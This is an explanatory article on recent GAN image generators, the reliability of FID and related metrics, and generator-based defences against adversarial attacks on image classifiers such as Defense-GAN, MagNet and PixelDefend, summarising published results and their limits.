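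R3GAN also adds two penalties, each (γ/2)·E[‖∇D‖²], one averaged over real images and the other over generated ones. They push the discriminator's slope towards 0, whereas the Wasserstein penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues pushes it towards 1. A slope of 0 keeps the generator in place once it matches the data, when any remaining slope would push it away again. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues proved that training with their loss converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

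Each image in the StackedMNIST dataset combines three digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds. A small GAN trained on it with the relativistic loss and both penalties produced all 1,000. With the classic loss and both penalties it produced 693, and without the penalty on generated images training diverged with either loss. The full R3GAN beat StyleGAN2 on portraits, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78, and on ImageNet, without StyleGAN2's many special tricks.

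*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) combines a version of this loss with two techniques from diffusion models. Its model, GAT, first released in September 2025, uses transformers for both networks and works in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. The generator produces a compressed image of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder's decoder expands this into the 196,608 numbers of a 256 × 256 colour picture.

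Enlarging the networks made training diverge at first. At a given learning rate, a wider network's output changes more with each update, so Hyun and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width. They also found that the generator's early layers contributed little to the image. To make these layers useful, they took intermediate images from several depths, added noise to them (most to the earliest), and gave them to the discriminator along with the final image.

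After these changes, the FID improved steadily with more training computation. Doubling the computation lowers the FID by about 27%, according to the curve fitted by Hyun and colleagues. Enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, which fits Arora and colleagues' theory that the discriminator's size limits how much variety it can enforce.

Hyun, Lee and Heo's next paper, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), looked at GANs that judge intermediate images at several resolutions. Each intermediate image only had to look realistic at its own resolution, so later layers could replace the picture that early layers had begun. The difference between an intermediate image and the final one was often more than 80% of the final image's magnitude. Their model, CAT, penalises this difference. The penalty improved a small version's FID from 5.43 to 4.06,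 and the largest version reached 1.56 with less than half of GAT's training computation.

### Comparing the scores

The FIDs in the table are for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels and come from the CAT paper. The recall figures for GANs come from Sauer and colleagues and the GAT paper, and those for the other models come from Xu and Wang (2026), *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*. A GAN makes an image in a single pass through its generator, while the diffusion and closely related flow models build each image over many steps.

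| Model | Type | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| GAT | GAN | 2.18 | 0.57 |
| CAT | GAN | 1.56 | no figure |
| DiT-XL/2 | many-step diffusion | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | many-step flow | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| LightningDiT-XL/2 | many-step flow | 1.35 | no figure |
| RAE + DiT-DH | many-step flow | 1.13 | 0.67 |

GANs can now produce good samples on ImageNet, despite the old claim that nobody can train them well on that dataset. CAT has a better FID than DiT-XL/2, which needs hundreds of network evaluations per image, but the best many-step model in the table has a much better FID than CAT.

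Small differences in FID can arise from retraining alone. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of a flow model that differed only in their random seeds, and generated ten sets of images from each. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Across several model sizes and lengths of training, retraining typically changed the FID by 1–2%. They advise treating a gap below about 2% as inconclusive and confirming any gap below 3–4% with several training runs.

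By this standard, StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 are tied. GAT's FID is about 5% lower than StyleGAN-XL's, which is probably a real difference, and CAT's is 28% lower than GAT's, which is almost certainly a real one. But Dufour and colleagues measured only one family of flow models, and GANs could well vary more. Sauer and colleagues mention that BigGAN's performance differs significantly between training runs.

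Changing the features used to compute the FID can also reverse a ranking. After 40 passes through the data, GAT had a worse FID than StyleGAN-XL, 2.96 against 2.30. With features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, GAT already scored better, at 2.21 against 2.62. Hyun and colleagues warn that ImageNet-pretrained discriminators, such as StyleGAN-XL's, lower the FID by more than the improvement in the images justifies.

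Newer one-step and few-step models have even lower FIDs, and several of them combine adversarial training with other methods. Xu and Wang first trained their model, FiST, to imitate a pretrained flow model, then refined it against a discriminator. It reached an FID of 1.47 in one step and 1.11 in three, and the three-step version had the highest recall in their comparison, 0.69. Adversarial training therefore need not destroy variety, at least when it starts from a model that already covers much of the data. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (October 2026) reports a one-step model with a lower FID than both LightningDiT-XL/2 and RAE + DiT-DH.

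The lowest FIDs in Xu and Wang's comparison, 0.72, belong to one-step models trained to directly minimise the Fréchet distance used in FID or similar ones, so a low FID is weaker evidence for these models. *AdvFD* (2026), which introduced one of them, therefore also reports distances averaged over six image networks, three of which were not used in training. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses the same two checks.

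*Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compares images using 14 networks, on a scale where real photographs score 1. The best previously released ImageNet generator scored about 2.05, and the paper's own model scored 1.30. By this broader measure, sets of generated images were still distinguishable from sets of real ones, even though some of the FIDs were close to zero.

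### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals proposed a test that is closer to what a prior needs. If a generator has learned the data, a classifier trained on its images should also work on real photographs. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) on the result, and measured its accuracy on real validation photographs. They called this accuracy the classification accuracy score. At 256 × 256 pixels, the results were:

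| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| VQ-VAE-2 copies of real photographs | 69.90% | 8.69 |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07% | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 15.66% | 14.37 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.11% | 20.75 |

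Training the classifier on BigGAN-deep images instead of real ones lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points, even at BigGAN-deep's best setting. The share of photographs whose correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses fell from 91.47% to 65.92%. The classifier got every validation photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas wrong. On six classes, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than when trained on real images.

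Missing variety is probably a large part of the reason. Lowering the truncation setting, which makes the images look better but vary less, reduced accuracy to 5.11%. Flaws in the generated images could also mislead a classifier, but the slight flaws in the VQ-VAE-2 copies lowered accuracy by only about three points. New images from VQ-VAE-2 also gave an accuracy 12 points higher than BigGAN-deep's, despite a much worse FID. VQ-VAE-2 is a likelihood-based model, and training penalises such models heavily for leaving out images.

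The problem was not limited to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training on BigGAN images reduced accuracy from 92.58% to 71.87%.

The test is better at identifying bad generators than good ones. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a good score would not prove that a generator is accurate. A model that memorised the training set would score exactly as well as the real data. A model that mixed real-looking images with obvious noise could do the same, because the noise need not affect how the classifier treats photographs.

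Later diffusion models have come much closer to real data. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a score of 69.24% for a version of Google's text-to-image model Imagen fine-tuned on ImageNet, using images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Imagen was also trained on a large collection of other images, so this score doesn't show how much a model could learn from ImageNet alone. There appear to be no published scores for StyleGAN-XL, GAT or CAT, so it is unclear how much of BigGAN's 30-point gap the newer GANs have closed.

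### Coverage and reconstruction in newer GANs

GAT's recall of 0.57 means that about 43% of real images fall outside its range, even by this lenient measure. The main text of the CAT paper gives no recall. Neither paper's main text reports how accurately its model can reproduce a given photograph, so the representation error of both models is unknown.

StyleGAN-XL provides the best available evidence, and its reconstructions were poor. Sauer and colleagues measured the FID between 512 × 512 validation photographs and their reconstructions, as well as the pixel error. The FID was 21.7 for StyleGAN-XL and 47.5 for BigGAN, while images that StyleGAN-XL generated freely at that size had an FID of 2.41. Searching for a code that matched a real photograph evidently produced less natural images than drawing codes at random.

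GAT and CAT need a class label, which would complicate their use as priors because a defender does not know the correct class of an incoming image. The search would have to cover the separate ranges of all 1,000 classes or depend on a guess that an attacker might have influenced. Both models also produce compressed images, so any detail that the autoencoder's decoder cannot reproduce adds to the representation error, however good the generator is.

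The length of the latent code also limits which images a GAN can generate. StyleGAN-XL's code has 64 numbers, so its range has at most 64 dimensions for each class. This is just enough for Huang, Chen and Chung's highest estimate for an ImageNet class, 59, but the method based on diffusion models estimated 152 dimensions for the handwritten digit 9. If ImageNet classes have that many dimensions or more, a 64-number code cannot reproduce all the images in a class, however low the model's FID is.

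## How a generator is used to protect a classifier

GANs model handwritten digits and centred faces much better than ImageNet photographs, and researchers first used them to protect classifiers on these simpler datasets. If adversarial noise has pushed an image off the data manifold, a defender can find the closest image the generator can produce and classify that instead. The closest generated image to a slightly altered 7 should still be a 7. The defender doesn't have to change the classifier or know how the attacker made the noise.

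In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the idea that adversarial noise moves images away from the data. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that can compute the probability of an image, on CIFAR-10. They then attacked a standard classifier in four ways, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Both the attacks and random noise of the same size made the images less probable, but the random noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the strongest attack lowered it to 0%. Moving an image away from the data is therefore not enough to fool a classifier, because the direction of the change also matters.

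### Invert-and-classify

In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a defence called invert-and-classify, which has three steps:

1. Use gradient descent to find a latent code z* whose image G(z*) is as close as possible to the input x.
2. If the distance ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at least some threshold t, reject the input as unnatural.
3. Otherwise, classify G(z*) instead of x.

Without the second step, a system for reading digits would turn a photograph of a cat into the nearest digit and classify that. The threshold has to be larger than the usual representation error, or the system will reject legitimate images.

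The method was tested on a classifier that labelled CelebA faces as male or female. The generator was a GAN with a latent code of 128 numbers. The tests used the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it.

| Images | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with invert-and-classify |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 84% |
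| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | 1% | 82% |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 77% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0% | 66% |

Projection alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean faces by 13 percentage points because the reconstruction was imperfect. The weakest attack lowered it by only two more.

These attacks targeted the classifier without its defence. Attacking the whole system is harder because the attacker must work out how a change to the input affects the result of a search that typically takes more than 2,000 steps. Ilyas and colleagues could not make such an attack work. They also trained a network to imitate the whole system and attacked that network, but few of the resulting images fooled the real system. But in the 2019 version of their paper, they broke the defence with a different attack.

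### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) independently developed nearly the same method in *Defense-GAN*. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on clean images. For each input, Defense-GAN runs L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting codes, then gives the classifier the generated image it finds closest to the input. In most experiments, L was 200 and R was 10. The classifier can train on either the original images or the generator's reconstructions of them. With a perfect generator the choice would not matter, and in their black-box tests on MNIST the two versions performed about equally well.

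The number of steps has to suit both clean and attacked images. Samangouei and colleagues varied it on MNIST, using fast gradient sign images (ε = 0.3) that they had made against a substitute classifier:

| Steps, L | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

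With too few steps, the search finds only a rough, blurred likeness of the digit. More steps always helped on clean digits, but on attacked digits the search eventually reproduced some of the noise.

A linear generator shows how this can happen. Suppose each number in the code moves the image in its own direction, perpendicular to the others, by a distance s per unit. With step size α, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − 2αs². If α = 0.1 and s = 2, a step removes 80% of the error. If s = 0.1, a step removes only 0.2%, so 67% of the error remains after 200 steps and 4% after 1,600. The search therefore fits the strong directions, where s is large, before the weak ones. If the weak directions can reproduce part of the adversarial noise, that part also appears late, and stopping early leaves it out.

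Ilyas and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced the trained generator with an untrained network and fitted its weights to each image. On heavily attacked images, the network reproduced the noise if the fitting ran for more than 100 steps.

Restarts guard against poor local minima, and they greatly improved accuracy. With 100 steps and one starting code, a classifier protected by Defense-GAN labelled only 70.4% of clean digits correctly. Two starts raised this to 86.2%, five to 95.2% and 20 to 99.7%. If each start failed independently 30% of the time, both starts would fail on about 9% of digits. The actual error rate with two starts was 14%, probably because some digits are harder to invert than others.

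With 200 steps and 10 restarts, each image took about 0.68 seconds on one graphics processor, so a test set of 10,000 images would take nearly two hours. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Restarts add much less time because they can run in parallel, and an image with only one start still took 0.54 seconds. *Invert and Defend* (2019) proposed using an encoder to supply a good starting code.

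### Defense-GAN's results under attack

In the white-box experiments, the attacker knew the classifier, the generator and the random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on reconstructed images. A, B and C were convolutional networks, and D was fully connected. The figures below are for the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, or 30% of the full pixel range.

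| Dataset and classifier | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, B | 96.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, C | 99.6% | 33.1% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, D | 99.2% | 3.8% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, A | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B | 74.7% | 10.2% | 62.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C | 93.3% | 13.9% | 89.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, D | 89.2% | 8.2% | 87.5% |

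A version of the fast gradient attack that starts with a small random change gave similar results. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST was between 91.6% and 98.9%. Adversarial training did much worse on MNIST, with accuracy between 6.0% and 78.6% under the plain fast gradient attack. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that Defense-GAN was effective against white-box and black-box attacks.

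Defense-GAN's black-box results cast doubt on its white-box figures. In the black-box tests, the attacker made images against a substitute classifier, again with ε = 0.3. Classifier A's accuracy with Defense-GAN was 93.1% or 91.4% on MNIST, depending on the substitute, but only 58.6% or 47.9% on Fashion-MNIST. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the same images, so Classifier A's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST cannot be much above 47.9%, even though the white-box test gave 87.9%. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box figures to the size of ε, which makes some pictures of clothes hard even for a person to recognise. But the white-box attack used the same ε, so it must have missed many perturbations that would have worked.

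The long search makes such failures likely, because an attacker calculating how the output depends on the input has to trace a change through all L steps. Samangouei and colleagues regarded this as an advantage of Defense-GAN, and found that classifier A's accuracy under attack was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. Poorer reconstructions may explain at least part of this difference, since using 25 steps also reduced accuracy on clean digits in the earlier test.

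An appendix reports white-box results for CelebA, again with male and female as the two classes. The images were 64 × 64 pixels, and the search used 200 steps and two starts. The four undefended classifiers labelled 94.6–96.5% of clean faces correctly. With Defense-GAN, they labelled 91.4–92.6% correctly under the fast gradient attack, but only 74.7–82.1% under Carlini–Wagner. Random guessing between two classes gives about 50%, so the Carlini–Wagner result is weaker than the same accuracy would be on a ten-class dataset.

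### Detecting an attack by its reconstruction error

If clean images lie close to the generator's range and attacked ones further away, the distance that remains after the search can reveal an attack. Samangouei and colleagues flagged an image when ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeded a threshold. They varied the threshold and compared the share of attacked images flagged with the share of clean images wrongly flagged. The test worked well for large perturbations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, especially when the search used many steps and restarts. For very small perturbations, it could not detect most attacks without also flagging many clean images.

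Large perturbations are easier to detect from reconstruction error than small ones. Bora and colleagues measured a squared error of about 0.005 per pixel when they reproduced clean MNIST digits with a VAE. A fast gradient attack with ε = 0.3 can add as much as 0.09 per pixel, which is easy to notice by comparison. With ε = 0.05, it adds at most 0.0025, and ordinary differences in how well the generator reproduces individual digits could easily hide that. *Invert and Defend* measures the distance between a network's internal features instead, because pixel error is a poor measure of how different two pictures are.

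### Defences with other generative models

A search is slow, so some researchers trained a network to move images back towards the manifold in a single pass. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. One or more autoencoders act as detectors, and the system rejects any image they reproduce badly. Another autoencoder, the reformer, processes the remaining images before they reach the classifier. To catch attacks that leave only a small reconstruction error, MagNet can also compare the classifier's outputs for an image and for an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. These outputs should be nearly the same if the image is clean.

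Meng and Chen reported that MagNet's accuracy was above 99% on nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. These figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer, so MagNet could reach 100% on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that got only 90.6% of clean images right. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen acknowledged that the attack always succeeded when the attacker also knew the reformer. They suggested training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. With eight autoencoders, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 0% when the attacker guessed the right one and about 92% otherwise, so the average was about 7/8 of 92%, or 81%.

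*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) also uses a single pass, but its generator takes an attacked image as input instead of a random code. Unlike the other defences here, it learns from adversarial examples, training on pairs of an image attacked with the fast gradient sign method and its clean original. The loss combines the pixel error with a discriminator's score for whether the output looks like a clean image.

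Shen and colleagues reported that APE-GAN reduced the error rate under fast gradient attacks from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. The error rate on clean ImageNet photographs rose only from 22.9% to 24.0%. APE-GAN's generator receives the whole picture and can pass most of it through unchanged, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the photograph from a short code.

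The results depended heavily on the attack. On MNIST, APE-GAN's error rate was 1.2% for one version of Carlini–Wagner but 38.6% for an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, found more generally that a defence often works against particular attacks, but no single method handles all of them.

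Shen and colleagues called their tests white-box because the attacker knew the classifier, but the attacks did not account for APE-GAN. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) calls such attacks "oblivious" and argues that security against them is not useful. An evaluation of both defences, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), reports attacks that bypassed them almost every time.

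PixelDefend differs from these methods because its PixelCNN is an explicit model. A PixelCNN goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts a probability for each of the 256 possible values of the next number, given all the numbers before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend aims to find the most probable image within a small ℓ∞ distance of the input, but computing this exactly is too hard. A standard gradient-based optimiser usually produced images even less probable than the attacked ones. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy procedure that goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within the allowed distance. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 16/255, and the procedure processed 3.6 images per second. Because the output stays close to the input,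 PixelDefend cannot replace a photograph with a completely different one, which can happen with a GAN that has poor coverage.

The same model can also detect attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it therefore performs the functions of both MagNet's detector and its reformer. PixelDefend compares the probability the model assigns to an input with those it assigns to the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the input, the input's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, an input more probable than only 499 of them has a p-value of about 1%, which makes it suspicious.

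Song and colleagues claimed that combining PixelDefend with adversarial training, rather than using adversarial training alone, raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST and from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10. For an ordinarily trained ResNet, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 0% to 74% on Fashion-MNIST and from 0% to 46% on CIFAR-10. It also lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%.

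They also tried to attack the purification and the classifier together. The gradients vanished over the thousands of purification steps, and the attack took ten hours to produce 100 images, none of which fooled the system. They invited other researchers to try, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon reported a successful attack.

### What the defence assumes

The triangle inequality limits how far the projection of an attacked image onto a generator's range can be from the clean image. Let x be a clean image at distance η from the range, and let the attacker add a perturbation δ of length at most ε, with all distances in the ℓ2 norm. The generated image closest to x is at most η + ε from the attacked image x + δ. If the search finds the generated image closest to x + δ, that image is also within η + ε of x + δ, and therefore within η + 2ε of x. The defence is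 then certain to work if the classifier correctly labels every generated image within η + 2ε of x.

Clean images therefore have to lie close to the range, so that η is small. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the average distance shrinks to zero during training if the networks are large enough and the generator's distribution converges to the data's. Real GANs may not meet these conditions, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that a badly trained GAN would reduce accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

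The bound also requires the search to find the closest image, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The rejection threshold t in invert-and-classify partly protects against a failed search. If the system accepts x + δ, the image it passes on is less than t from x + δ, and so less than t + ε from x, even if the search stopped at a poor local minimum.

The defence also assumes that attacked images lie outside the generator's range and that projecting them onto it restores the right class. But an attacker can aim for noise that lies along the range, which projection does not remove. Meng and Chen made similar assumptions for MagNet and took their results as evidence for them, but conceded that the attacks they used might have been too weak.

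## What happens to the defence beyond small datasets

When a system purifies an attacked image with a generator, the result can differ from the original because the attacker changed the image and because the generator cannot reproduce it exactly. Both differences are fairly small for handwritten digits, but for varied photographs the generator's error can be many times larger than the attacker's change.

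### The error budget

In the 2019 version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues worked out how far apart these errors can push two projected images. Suppose that every real image lies within η of the generator's range, and that the system also uses η as its threshold for rejecting unnatural inputs. Let x be a real image and x′ an attacked copy at an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The search returns G(z) for x and G(z′) for x′. Getting from one projection to the other takes three steps:

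- From G(z) to x is at most η.
- From x to x′ is at most ε.
- From x′ to G(z′) is at most η, because otherwise the system would reject x′.

By the triangle inequality, the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. Without the rejection threshold, x′ could lie as far as η + ε from the range, and the limit would be 2η + 2ε. If the classifier gives the same label to any two generated images whose distance apart is within the limit, no attack within the budget can change its answer.

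Ilyas and colleagues used ε = 1.5 when training their MNIST classifier, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If η = 1, the limit 2η + ε is 3.5. If η = 10, the limit is 21.5, and the attacker's change accounts for only 7% of it.

Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, and changing k pixels this way moves it by √k. A distance of 3.5 is therefore equivalent to changing about 12 pixels, which might be enough to turn a 4 into a 9 by closing its top. A distance of 21.5 is equivalent to changing 462 of the 784 pixels. MNIST's pixel values have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical digit is about 9.4 from a blank image. Since pixel values cannot be negative, two such digits are at most about 13 apart.

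With η = 10, the classifier would have to give nearly all digits the same label to meet the condition. No useful classifier can do this, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any useful classifier once 2η + ε exceeds the distance between classes. The defence might still work, because the limit is reached only if all three steps go in the same direction, but the argument is no longer a reason to expect the defence to work.

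The VAE that Bora and colleagues used on MNIST had a measured squared reconstruction error of 0.005 per pixel, which makes η about 2 and the limit about 5.5. On ImageNet photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, StyleGAN-XL's typical reconstruction error was 21% of the full scale, while an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 changes each pixel value by at most 1.6% of the full scale. In ℓ2 terms, the reconstruction error η is about 187 and the attack size ε is about 14, so the limit is about 389. These are typical errors, so a threshold that accepted most real images would have to be higher still.

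A poor generator also makes the classifier harder to train. Ilyas and colleagues trained their classifier to give similar outputs for generated images within 2η + 2ε of each other. They warned that a large η could make the classifier too cautious and therefore less robust on real images.

Projection also lowers accuracy on clean images, because it moves them by as much as η. A rough reconstruction may still show whether an image contains a shoe or trousers, but it can lose the markings that distinguish one breed of dog from another. On ImageNet, confusing two breeds counts as an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be meaningful, so its ImageNet attacks had to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class, picked at random.

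### From digits to clothes

To study the effect of a more complex dataset, Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with the same settings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which share a format. In their black-box tests with ε = 0.3, they paired four classifiers with two substitute networks and tried two versions of the defence on each pair. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 94% on MNIST and from 37% to 61% on Fashion-MNIST.

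The version with a classifier trained on reconstructions raised average accuracy over the eight pairs from 50% to 92% on MNIST, but only from 35% to 49% on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training did better than both versions in six of the eight Fashion-MNIST pairs, even when its training attacks were half as large as the attacker's. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of attack used in the test.

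Samangouei and colleagues also varied ε for a single classifier and substitute, using 400 steps and 10 restarts:

| ε | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Raising the attack size ε from 0.10 to 0.30 lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST but by less than six on MNIST, so the dataset matters as well as the size of the attack.

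Part of the problem appears even without an attack. With 200 steps, a classifier trained on original images correctly labelled 97.1% of reconstructed digits, but only 83.7% of reconstructed clothes from Fashion-MNIST. Training it on reconstructions raised these figures to 98.6% and 91.5%. The larger gain for clothes suggests that the generator reproduced them less faithfully. The Fashion-MNIST figures are erratic, though. In one series, accuracy on clean images fell from 77.9% to 67.3% when restarts rose from two to five, although more restarts should help.

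MNIST may also make a defence look better than it is. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, point out that nearly all its pixels are black or white. An attack with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes the attack. They found that the leading form of adversarial training did little better than this rounding against ℓ∞ attacks. Photographs of clothes contain many shades of grey, which rounding would destroy.

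The published evidence for Defense-GAN does not extend to CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients* tested nine defences in 2018, eight of them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It tested Defense-GAN on MNIST because nobody had shown that the method worked on CIFAR-10. The missing result suggests, but does not prove, that the method fails there, since a success would have been worth reporting.

### An untrained network for ImageNet

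Ilyas and colleagues thought an accurate generator for ImageNet was too hard to train, so in 2017 they proposed a workaround that used the deep image prior, an existing restoration method that needs no training images. The method starts with a convolutional network with random weights. For each incoming picture, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's output resembles that picture.

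The prior comes from the network's design. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the image, which helps them produce smooth areas, edges and repeated textures. Gradient descent therefore usually fits these before irregular noise. If training stops at the right moment, the network's output contains most of the picture and little of the noise. The classifier then receives this output instead of the original image.

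The network could eventually reproduce almost any image, including its noise, as could a trained generator whose weights are free to change. The protection therefore comes entirely from stopping the fitting early.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 randomly chosen images with ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier. The attack took 20 small gradient steps against the classifier. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so each ε in the table is twice what it would be on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

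| ε (pixels from −1 to 1) | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 52% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 71% | 35% | 1% | 30% |

Accuracy on clean images changes with ε because Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the stopping point to the strength of the attack. They allowed up to 500 steps for the two weaker attacks and up to 100 for the strongest. They also stopped if the mean squared error between the output and the input fell below 0.005.

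That error threshold could not have worked against the strongest attack. If the attacker changes every number by 0.1, the mean squared difference between the attacked image and the clean one is 0.01. An output with an error of 0.005 is closer to the attacked image than the clean photograph is, so it must contain some of the noise. Reconstructions made with more than 100 steps remained adversarial, but after only 100 steps the network hadn't reproduced enough of the photograph, and accuracy on clean images fell to 35%.

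The results in the table came from more than one setting, but a real defender does not know ε in advance, or whether anyone has attacked the image. Always using 100 steps would halve accuracy on clean photographs, while allowing 500 would let strong attacks through.

The attacker in the experiment used only the unprotected classifier's gradients, not an attack designed against the whole system, and Ilyas and colleagues claimed robustness only against attacks of this kind. Results from such tests can be far too optimistic. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes an ImageNet defence that altered images before classification, for example by compressing them or replacing small patches. In its designers' tests, the best versions kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack. An attack that took the alterations into account reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0%, even with the smallest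 budget the designers had considered.

The experiments in the 2019 version of Ilyas and colleagues' paper use only MNIST and CelebA. That version does not include the deep image prior defence or any ImageNet results. In it, Ilyas and colleagues identify the need for a good generative model as the approach's main limitation.

### One generative model per class

Other researchers did without a separate classifier. Schott and colleagues trained one VAE for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, their system searches each VAE for the best match and chooses the digit whose VAE gives the highest score. Apart from constants, the score for class c is

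max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) − ‖z‖²/2 ].

The first term penalises a poor match, with σ controlling how heavily, and the second penalises unusual latent codes.

This system has a guarantee of its own, which is easiest to see without the second term. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the range of the correct class's VAE, and d_c the distance to the nearest range of any other class. An attack of ℓ2 size ε can increase d_y by at most ε and decrease d_c by at most ε. The label therefore cannot change as long as

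ε < (d_c − d_y)/2.

If d_y = 2 and d_c = 6, for example, the image is safe from any attack smaller than 2. A representation error does no harm here if the other classes' models fit the image much worse. On varied photographs, though, the correct class's model may fit an image almost as badly as the others do. The guarantee also requires the search to find the closest match in every VAE. Schott and colleagues think their search came very close to this because the latent space was small and smooth.

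The evaluation used many attacks, including one designed for the system. The reported robustness on MNIST was better than that of earlier defences under three measures of distance, but adversarial training was still more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Most of the adversarial examples found also looked partly like the wrong digit to a person.

The search requires a lot of computation. It tries 8,000 random codes in each VAE and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. Classifying one digit therefore means generating 80,000 random images across the ten VAEs, and the same procedure with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need eight million per photograph.

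Accuracy was already a problem on datasets much smaller than ImageNet. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built similar classifiers that labelled more than 98% of clean MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, their fully generative versions labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Even PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model, reached only 72.4%, while ordinary classifiers reach about 95%. Li and colleagues therefore tested their fully generative classifiers on just two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs. For all ten classes, they gave the generative classifier features from an ordinary network.

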